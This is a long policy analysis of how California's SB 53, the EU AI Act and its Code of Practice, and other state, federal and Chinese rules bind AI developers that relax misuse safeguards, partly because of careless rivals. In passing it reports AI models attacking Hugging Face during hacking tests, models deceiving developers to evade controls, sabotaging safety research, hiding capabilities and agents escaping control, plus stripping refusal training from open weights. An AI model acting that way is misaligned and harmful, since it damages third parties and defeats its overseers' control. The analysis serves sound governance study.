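On May 28, OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as its framework under SB 53 and also uses for the European Union's code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document applies relevant parts of that approach to the company's legal duties.

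The legal framework has no equivalent of section 4.3 on careless rivals. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards is above "acceptable levels", unless it adds further measures. It also promises to document why it finds the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. Its second-highest tier for biological and chemical weapons keeps the Preparedness Framework's 2021 baseline.

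This does not make the legal framework stricter. OpenAI puts no number on acceptable risk, and its assessments may draw on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models", without specifying whose models. OpenAI could decide, partly because of a rival, that the danger from an unfiltered tier was acceptable, without breaking or amending the document. A rival could affect OpenAI's lowest tier for cyberattacks more directly, because that tier includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", and a free open-weight model is arguably such a resource.

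OpenAI left section 4.3 out of its legal framework, so it cannot point to the section as an agreed exception if California accuses it of breaking its SB 53 promises. But the section's conditions are also outside those promises. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard without rigorously confirming its rival's conduct, or failed to stay more protective than the rival, it would break the Preparedness Framework but perhaps not the law. If OpenAI had put the section in its legal framework, each condition would have been enforceable.

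Anthropic made the same division earlier. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The current version of that policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic deals elsewhere with SB 53's definition, which also covers much smaller disasters. The voluntary policy contains Anthropic's promises to delay when it leads, its duty to match a safer rival and the board's role in approving marginal-risk arguments.

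Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent developers from "quietly" abandoning their transparency practices as competition intensified. That fairly describes the law's effect on practices in the framework it requires, but not on the promise to pause, which Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic announced that change and gave its reasons, but SB 53 did not require it to do so, by Anthropic's own classification of the two documents.

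California could dispute the classification. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both voluntary documents arguably fit that definition. OpenAI also writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices. The companies could answer that the act requires them to publish and follow a framework, and that each has identified which document that is. Whether the most specific promises are binding depends on which reading is right.

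Even if the voluntary documents are not binding as frameworks, the ban on misleading statements still applies to them, because it covers anything a frontier developer publishes about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that certain filters were running when it had switched them off, the report's voluntary status would not protect the company. A promise about the future is harder to enforce this way, because a company that sincerely intended to delay a model and later changed its mind did not necessarily make a false statement.

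### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect, and it depended on how a developer's own framework was interpreted. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but treated it that way as a precaution because it could not rule out the possibility.

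*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework. According to the group, the framework required safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

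OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It was confident it had complied with SB 53.

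Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The Midas Project's strongest argument is about proof. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. When it faced similar uncertainty about cybersecurity, it assumed the model was dangerous, but for autonomy it accepted indirect evidence that the model was safe. The framework may have permitted this difference, but OpenAI took the less cautious approach where caution would have required additional safeguards.

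OpenAI's defence also depends on which part of SB 53 applies, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework. If a court found that the framework plainly required the safeguards, an honest misreading would not excuse OpenAI's failure to follow it. If the court found the wording ambiguous, it might well accept OpenAI's interpretation. And if the safety report had changed the framework's meaning instead of clarifying it, OpenAI might have had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

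The dispute shows how a developer could defend relaxing its safeguards without admitting that it had done so, although the case did not involve a rival's conduct. OpenAI argued that the requirement had never applied, so it did not have to say that it had lowered the requirement. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: a company writes a safety plan of its choice, changes it when necessary, and must not violate it or lie about it.

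The same accusation would face another obstacle today, because it rested on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has since distinguished from the framework it wrote for SB 53. According to Nolan's report, OpenAI replied by disputing what the Preparedness Framework meant, not whether the law made it binding.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

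### What California has enforced so far

California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 against any developer by early December 2026. In its largest case against an AI developer, the November lawsuit over OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the state relies on older, more general laws.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. KQED explained that developers must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and a break-in that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion of damage would not qualify on those grounds. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes such deception only in tests "designed to elicit this behavior", although KQED described the exclusion as covering the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI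 had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the state could have argued that some of the models' conduct was reportable.

Other states also invoked general laws. In a letter published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), the attorneys general of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, told OpenAI in August that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They demanded that it stop internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it could control them.

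California opened a formal investigation in September. A few weeks later, the California Department of Justice announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

The lawsuit followed on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI protects its released models with safeguards but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and testing. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control. California sued under its public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A violation of SB 53 could in principle support the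 claim of unlawful practices, but California brought neither claim under SB 53's own penalty section.

California's choice of laws makes sense given the remedies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. SB 53 allows a far larger fine for each violation, but its penalty section provides only for fines, so it does not authorise a court to order a developer to restore a safeguard. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so California can seek such an order under those laws, as it is now doing.

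The fines alone may not deter a large developer. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that could owe it, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The total could rise if a court counted many separate violations, but the act does not explain how to count them. Failing to apply a promised filter for 60 days might be one violation or 60. A finding that a company had broken its safety promises could hurt it more than the fine, especially if customers or other states then sued.

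Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security. This would fill the gap that the July attack exposed, but it would not limit a developer's freedom to remove misuse filters from a finished product.

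CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that by early October Newsom had signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards on AI systems and ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control. It did not report whether either bill amends SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, like California's law, requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but it sets a shorter reporting deadline and higher maximum fines. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates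 an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

For the developer that removed its biological filters, the higher fines would matter only if it had broken a promise or misled the public, and the shorter deadline only after an incident. A dedicated office could make more difference, because its staff could compare frameworks and ask why a safeguard had disappeared, instead of waiting for a whistleblower.

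Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, groups it with the Californian and New York laws as a step towards "a common baseline". This suggests that a developer would face broadly similar duties in all three states. It is weaker evidence about the details, since OpenAI wants a single national standard and so has a reason to stress what the laws have in common.

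### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. No federal law appears to have done so by early December 2026, although the Trump administration has repeatedly tried to restrict state regulation of AI.

Congress rejected the first proposal to ban state AI regulation, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. A later proposal would have used the annual defence bill to override state laws on AI risks, and 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, opened an inquiry into whether federal rules should override state AI laws. In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, CBS News reported. An executive order can direct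 federal agencies to challenge state laws, but it can't repeal them.

By June 2026, the debate had moved towards replacing state laws with a federal one. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, notes that two members of Congress from different parties, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had drafted the Great American AI Act. In the same week, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the rules that states have already agreed on into national law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would also strengthen CAISI, the federal government's centre for testing AI models, and make it the main institution for frontier safety.

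A federal version of SB 53 would bind developers in every state, but it would keep the law's weaknesses. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as a federal standard partly because nobody systematically checks whether developers comply. A stronger CAISI might help if it had the power to inspect developers' safeguards as well as test their models.

Anthropic wants Congress to override state laws only if it passes a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. Even then, Anthropic would let federal law displace only state rules on the functions Congress took over, such as testing for catastrophic risk. Anthropic would also preserve claims under general state law, such as those in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

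The effect of preemption on a developer would therefore depend on which state laws Congress displaced and whether it replaced them. If Congress displaced SB 53 without replacing it, a developer could again abandon its published framework without having to give California a justification. If Congress also displaced general state laws as they apply to AI, California would lose the claims it is now using to seek an order against OpenAI.

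## What does the EU AI Act require of a developer that relaxes safeguards?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce the risks those models pose, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to publish a plan and follow it. A developer that removes a safeguard in the EU must therefore be able to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer writes its own test of acceptable risk and doesn't need official approval before a release. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to challenge the result and fine the developer.

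### Which models and risks the act covers

The act's strictest duties for general-purpose models concern systemic risk, which Article 3 defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the models. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the act, lists major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples, and describes the risk as growing with a model's capabilities and reach. Article 3 sets no minimum number of deaths, so its definition could cover a smaller attack than SB 53's does.

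Capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever a rival releases a better model. Article 51 also sets a fixed threshold: a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to be covered in the EU but is not a frontier model in California.

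A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model's specific characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. Because the definition compares models' capabilities and not their safeguards, a rival's much more capable model might help with that argument, but a rival's poor safeguards would not.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. When a developer removes a misuse filter, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks matters most. Article 55 sets no level of acceptable risk and does not mention competitors.

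### What the Commission can do about a breach

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To assess whether the developer complies |
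| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, with access that can extend to source code | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request measures to reduce the risk | If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern |
| 93 | Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the developer | For an intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal to do what the Commission requested |

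The Commission can therefore ask a developer to restore a filter, which SB 53's penalty section does not let California do. Before making such a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding.

A fine can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. California would have to prove 600 separate violations of SB 53 to reach the same sum, because the maximum for each is $1 million. When setting a fine under the EU AI Act, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the fine is proportionate.

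### How the Code of Practice turns the duty into steps

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or how to decide that a risk is low enough. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in much of that detail. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting, and published the Code's Safety and Security chapter on July 10, 2025. The chapter is voluntary. A developer that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, though following the Code is not conclusive proof.

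CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

**Risk tiers.** Each signatory writes a safety framework that must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the signatory describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It chooses where to set the tiers but must justify them and explain how they keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

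The signatory compares its assessment of the model with these criteria. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or expects that it soon won't, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment. This duty is stronger than any in SB 53, although the signatory itself judges whether the risks are acceptable.

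The signatory must set a safety margin that allows for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and the possibility that attackers will get past its safeguards. Suppose it accepts a yearly chance of up to 1 per cent that its model will contribute to a serious attack. Its best estimate is 0.7 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be 1.1. The model would pass on the best estimate alone, but it fails once the margin covers that uncertainty. Signatories may also express the risk and the limit in words such as "moderate", which makes it much harder to check whether the margin is wide enough.

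A signatory can amend its safety framework, but the result must still be at least state of the art. It must record how and why it made each change. Within five business days of approving the amended framework internally, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also review the framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for example because a safeguard has become much less effective.

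Before selling a model, the signatory normally sends the AI Office a model report explaining in detail why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. The signatory must update the report if something materially undermines the explanation. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

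The state-of-the-art requirement means that competitors' conduct can raise a signatory's duties. If one developer invents a much better filter, the others' frameworks may no longer be good enough. Competitors are less likely to lower those duties by relaxing their own safeguards. Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, and a better filter would arguably remain there even if most companies stopped using it. Their definition of "best practice" depends partly on what developers accept, so that standard could slip if all developers relaxed together.

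### Can a rival's conduct make a risk acceptable?

The chapter has no equivalent of section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so it does not expressly permit signatories to lower their safeguards because a competitor has none. But it does not expressly forbid them to consider competitors either, and a developer that wanted to do so would find some support in the text.

Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information that does not depend on their own model, for example through a market analysis of what other models can do. Signatories must consider the results of this analysis when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They can also define their tiers partly by estimates of risk or "other suitable metrics". A developer could try to write a framework that measures only the risk its model adds to the risk from existing models, and then cite its market analysis to show that the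 added risk is small.

A developer could also exploit the description of weapons risk, which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers but doesn't specify a baseline. If a rival has already lowered those barriers, the developer could claim that its own model barely lowers them further. This resembles the old argument about whether Meta's model "uniquely" enabled an attack. The argument is weaker here because lower barriers are only one example within a broader category, risks from enabling attacks or accidents.

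The case against taking a rival's carelessness into account is stronger. The chapter's test, stated repeatedly, is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and a model that helps an attacker creates such a risk even if another model could have given the same help. A signatory must also show that the overall risk is acceptable and measure its safeguards against the state of the art. Signatories have agreed to resolve doubts about the chapter's meaning in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

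Samwald and colleagues also wrote one explicit exception that depends on other developers, but it covers only security. Under Commitment 6, a signatory does not have to apply the chapter's security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The exception applies whether or not the open-weight model's developer was careful, and it could free a signatory from protecting the weights of an older model as soon as someone releases a better open-weight model. The drafters included no similar exception for misuse filters, which suggests that they did not intend a rival's release to remove the need for those.

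A developer can therefore use a rival's model as evidence about the size of a risk, but the rival's lack of safeguards does not by itself make the risk acceptable. The developer would still have to apply the safety margin. In the earlier invented example, removing a developer's safeguards while a rival's unprotected model was available added up to 1.4 percentage points to the yearly risk. A developer with a limit of 1 percentage point could pass on its most favourable estimate, but it would fail with a proper margin if it could not rule out the less favourable ones.

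The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, also made no allowance for careless competitors in its rules for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. Those rules were stricter than the final Code's in one respect. For each main risk, signatories had to identify at least one tier that would be unacceptable, particularly without appropriate safeguards. In the final Code, the corresponding tier only has to be one that the model has not reached.

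The second draft required signatories to define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale", which would have made it easier to tell whether one developer's safeguards were weaker than another's. The drafters removed this requirement in the third draft because it conflicted with letting each developer define tiers in its own way. In their notes on these changes, the drafters don't mention deleting any permission to relax safeguards because of rivals, but this is only indirect evidence about the first two drafts.

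### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

Appendix 2.2 does allow a comparison with another model, which could be a competitor's, but for a different purpose. A signatory can avoid some testing and reporting if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, and the new model must meet three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm;
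- its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- no known difference between the two, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

A model that qualifies does not need independent external testing for that risk, and the signatory does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly update to its report. The signatory still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable and apply appropriate safeguards.

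OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework cites Appendix 2.2 as one reason for not updating a model report. Another of its reasons is slightly looser than the Code's. The Code excuses a signatory from the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what it has access to) have not changed. OpenAI's exception applies if capabilities have not "materially" changed, and does not mention propensities or affordances. OpenAI does promise a separate update if anything materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable.

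The drafters warned in the third draft that an overly broad definition of similar models would "potentially open a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback. The final version is broader in some ways and narrower in others.

| | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship between the models | The new model comes directly from the reference model, for example by fine-tuning | No such relationship needed |
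| What the reference model has passed | The Code's full risk process | The full process, or release before the Code's publication |
| Models the developer is assumed to know well enough | Its own and fully open-source models | Its own, and others for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights |

The new model no longer has to be derived from the reference model, so a competitor's model can in principle serve as the reference. In practice, a signatory will seldom know enough about a competitor's closed model to use it this way. An open-weight model is easier to examine, but its weights don't reveal everything a full assessment needs, such as how its developer trained it. The signatory must allow a wide safety margin for whatever it doesn't know.

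A careless rival's model faces a more basic obstacle, because a reference model cannot qualify if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A developer that justified removing its own filters on the grounds that the rival's model already gives attackers dangerous help would also have to argue that the same model is safe enough to be a reference.

The rule's more likely weakness is that risk could rise gradually from one of a company's models to the next. A signatory can disregard a minor increase in capability if it does not materially increase the risk, and each new model could then become the reference for the next without any outside test. Every model in the chain must pass its own risk assessment, which should limit this, but those assessments would depend more heavily on the developer's own work.

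### The unfiltered tier under EU law

The developer in the earlier example removes its biological filters from one tier open to any paying business, citing a rival's unprotected model. If it has signed the chapter, it first needs to check whether its existing report still holds. The report had to list the model's safeguards and explain why the risk was acceptable. If that explanation relied on the filters, removing them undermines it.

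The developer would have a weaker argument in Europe than under SB 53 that a filter is separate from the model. Samwald and colleagues treat copies of a model with different safeguards as versions of that model, and signatories must report how the versions differ. A model filtered on most tiers but not on one would therefore have at least two versions, and the developer would have to assess the unfiltered one.

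Timing is the largest practical difference from California's SB 53. When a deliberate change to a model triggers a new report, the signatory must finish the report and the full risk assessment before it offers the changed model to customers. It then has five business days to send the report to the AI Office. Under SB 53, it could drop the filters first and publish any change to its framework up to 30 days later.

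The developer would probably fail the assessment. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is likely to have reached a tier for which the developer's framework requires safeguards, and the rival's release has not changed what the model can do. The developer could amend the framework to require less, but it would have to give the AI Office its reasons and show that the weaker version was still state of the art. A competitor's lack of filters would explain the change, but it would not show that the risk was acceptable or that the amended framework was state of the art.

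The developer would have a better case if the tier admitted only vetted researchers. Limiting access to vetted users is one of the safeguards the Code suggests, and the drafters encourage methods that reduce biological risk without unduly hindering beneficial medical research. Identity checks, monitoring and a narrow group of users might keep the risk acceptable without the filter, whether or not the rival existed.

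If the developer went ahead anyway, the Commission could request its reasoning, test the unfiltered version and ask the developer to restore the filters. The developer might reply that this would be disproportionate, because attackers would use the rival's model instead. That argument could affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate. It would be harder to use against a request to restore the filters, which would burden the developer much less than withdrawing the whole model.

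### Developers that have not signed

Signing the Code is optional, but Article 55 binds every developer whose model it covers. According to a copy of the Commission's list quoted by AI for Less Suffering, the signatories include Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

A developer that has not signed the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. If it removed the same filters, it would still have to assess and mitigate the risk, but it would not be bound by the Code's safety margins, its five-day deadline or the rule that a new assessment comes first. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that such developers may receive more requests for information, because it knows less about how they comply.

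A signatory that breaks the Code is not automatically fined either, because fines under Article 101 are for breaches of the act. But it would lose its simplest way of showing that it had complied with the act, and the AI Office would already hold documents showing what it had promised. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) called the Code a "powerful incentive" towards measurably safer practices. The article appeared more than a year before the Commission could impose its first fine, and the strength of the incentive depends on whether developers expect the Commission to impose fines.

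By early December 2026, the Commission was not known to have used these powers to fine a developer or ask one to restrict a model. It had held them for only four months, and requests for information need not become public, so this is weak evidence of how strictly it will act. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, shortly before the powers took effect. The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and it sets no minimum amount of damage. The attack was therefore arguably reportable in Europe, even if SB 53 did not require a report in California.

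## Which rivals lie beyond California and EU law, and can they set the benchmark?

Some developers fall outside California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act because their models or revenues are too small, or because they offer nothing in Europe, keep their models for internal use or build them for a government. Others are legally covered but have no staff or assets that a regulator could reach. The rivals American developers usually have in mind are Chinese companies that publish their model weights, and it is often uncertain which of these descriptions fits them.

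### Too little computing power or revenue

SB 53 has no exemption for foreign or open-weight developers, so a Chinese company can be a frontier developer under Californian law. The full set of duties applies only if the company has used more than 10^26 computing operations on a model and its group earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | A model above 10^26 operations |
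|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Uncertain |
| Xiaomi | Yes | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Moonshot AI | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Z.ai | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Alibaba earns most of its money from online shopping, and Xiaomi from phones and other devices. That revenue counts towards the $500 million, but neither company is a frontier developer if all its models are below the computing threshold. DeepSeek's total would include the revenue of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder also controls, because the act combines the revenue of companies under common control.

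The size of a model does not settle how much computing its training took. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, but many large models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word). A common rule of thumb multiplies the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens, and then by 6. Suppose a model of this size used 50 billion parameters per token and learned from 40 trillion tokens, both invented figures. Its initial training would have taken

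6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The EU would presume that this model poses a systemic risk, but its training compute would be about an eighth of California's threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach that threshold with the same training data, it would need to use more than 400 billion parameters per token or undergo a great deal of additional reinforcement learning.

Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract them is distillation, or training a new model on a stronger model's answers. A distilled model could be dangerous even if its training took much less computing than the original's. The European Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the 10^25 threshold,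 but California would have to amend its definition to cover it.

SB 53 also leaves out companies that only host other developers' models, because it covers those that "trained or initiated the training", as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An American cloud company could offer Kimi K3 without any filters and have no obligations under the act.

### No European product, or no product at all

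Under Article 2 of the EU act, a developer must comply if it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count uploading the weights to a public repository as placing the model on the market, so a Chinese developer that does this is covered even if it has no European office. The exception is a developer that clearly excludes use in the EU. If a European company builds an excluded model into its own product anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, and it would take on the provider's duties without having seen how the model was trained.

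Article 54 requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU but no access to servers in Beijing, and a developer that ignores the rest of the act might not appoint a representative either.

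Free and open-source models are exempt from the representative rule and from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Kimi K3 might not qualify in any case, because Moonshot released it under a restrictive licence and the Commission expects an open-source licence to allow free use, modification and distribution.

A foreign developer that trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research has not placed it on the EU market, so the developer generally has no duties under the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 could cover the developer because the law's duties begin with training, but California would struggle to find out that the model existed. The EU act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and neither California nor the EU could make a foreign army publish a safety framework.

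### What can the EU do once weights are public?

The EU has the most influence over an open-weight model before the developer releases the weights. If the model poses a systemic risk, its developer must assess and mitigate that risk like any other developer, and it has to rely on safeguards that still work when it no longer controls the model.

The Commission can still fine the developer or ask it to withdraw the model after publication. Withdrawal could close the official download page and the developer's own hosted service in Europe, but it would not delete the copies people already have. Someone who removes a model's refusal training would not normally take over the developer's duties either. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a person who modifies a model becomes its provider after using about a third of the computing that went into the original, and removing refusals takes far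 less.

How much a fine would hurt depends on what a company has in Europe. Alibaba and Xiaomi both do business there and would have something to lose. A start-up whose model Europeans download for free might have nothing there for the Commission to collect.

### What Chinese law requires

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They hold providers responsible for illegal content and require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion. They do not cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they do little to control what foreigners do with downloaded weights.

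Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that Chinese cybersecurity rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls that bear more directly on dangerous capabilities. Its notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that China would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that happens to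 write good malware would count as banned technology.

The draft also has large exceptions. A company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an app or a programming interface without an export licence, and would automatically get a licence to release restricted technology as open source. The controls don't cover technology already in the public domain.

Until the new list takes effect, companies must register before exporting the technologies on it. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reported that two developers had completed this process. The registration mainly covers who is exporting what, to whom, for what purpose and at what price, so this "approval" is not evidence that either company's safeguards work.

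Chinese developers have nevertheless become more cautious about their models' hacking abilities. According to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model, and Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Moonshot filtered hacking material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced this about a week after the government published its draft, too soon for the draft to have prompted the filtering. But officials had been consulting companies since the first half of the year, so Moonshot may have known about the proposal in advance.

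### How far behind are they?

Three organisations have estimated the lag in months. *Open-weight models*, by the American research group Epoch AI, compares open-weight models with closed ones from any country. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), compares Chinese models with American ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking.

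| Assessor | Model | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber and science | About 8 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 on short tasks, just under 7 on a simulated attack |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 5 on short tasks, more than 7 on a simulated attack |
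| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Every 200 points on the scale it uses to report the results triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

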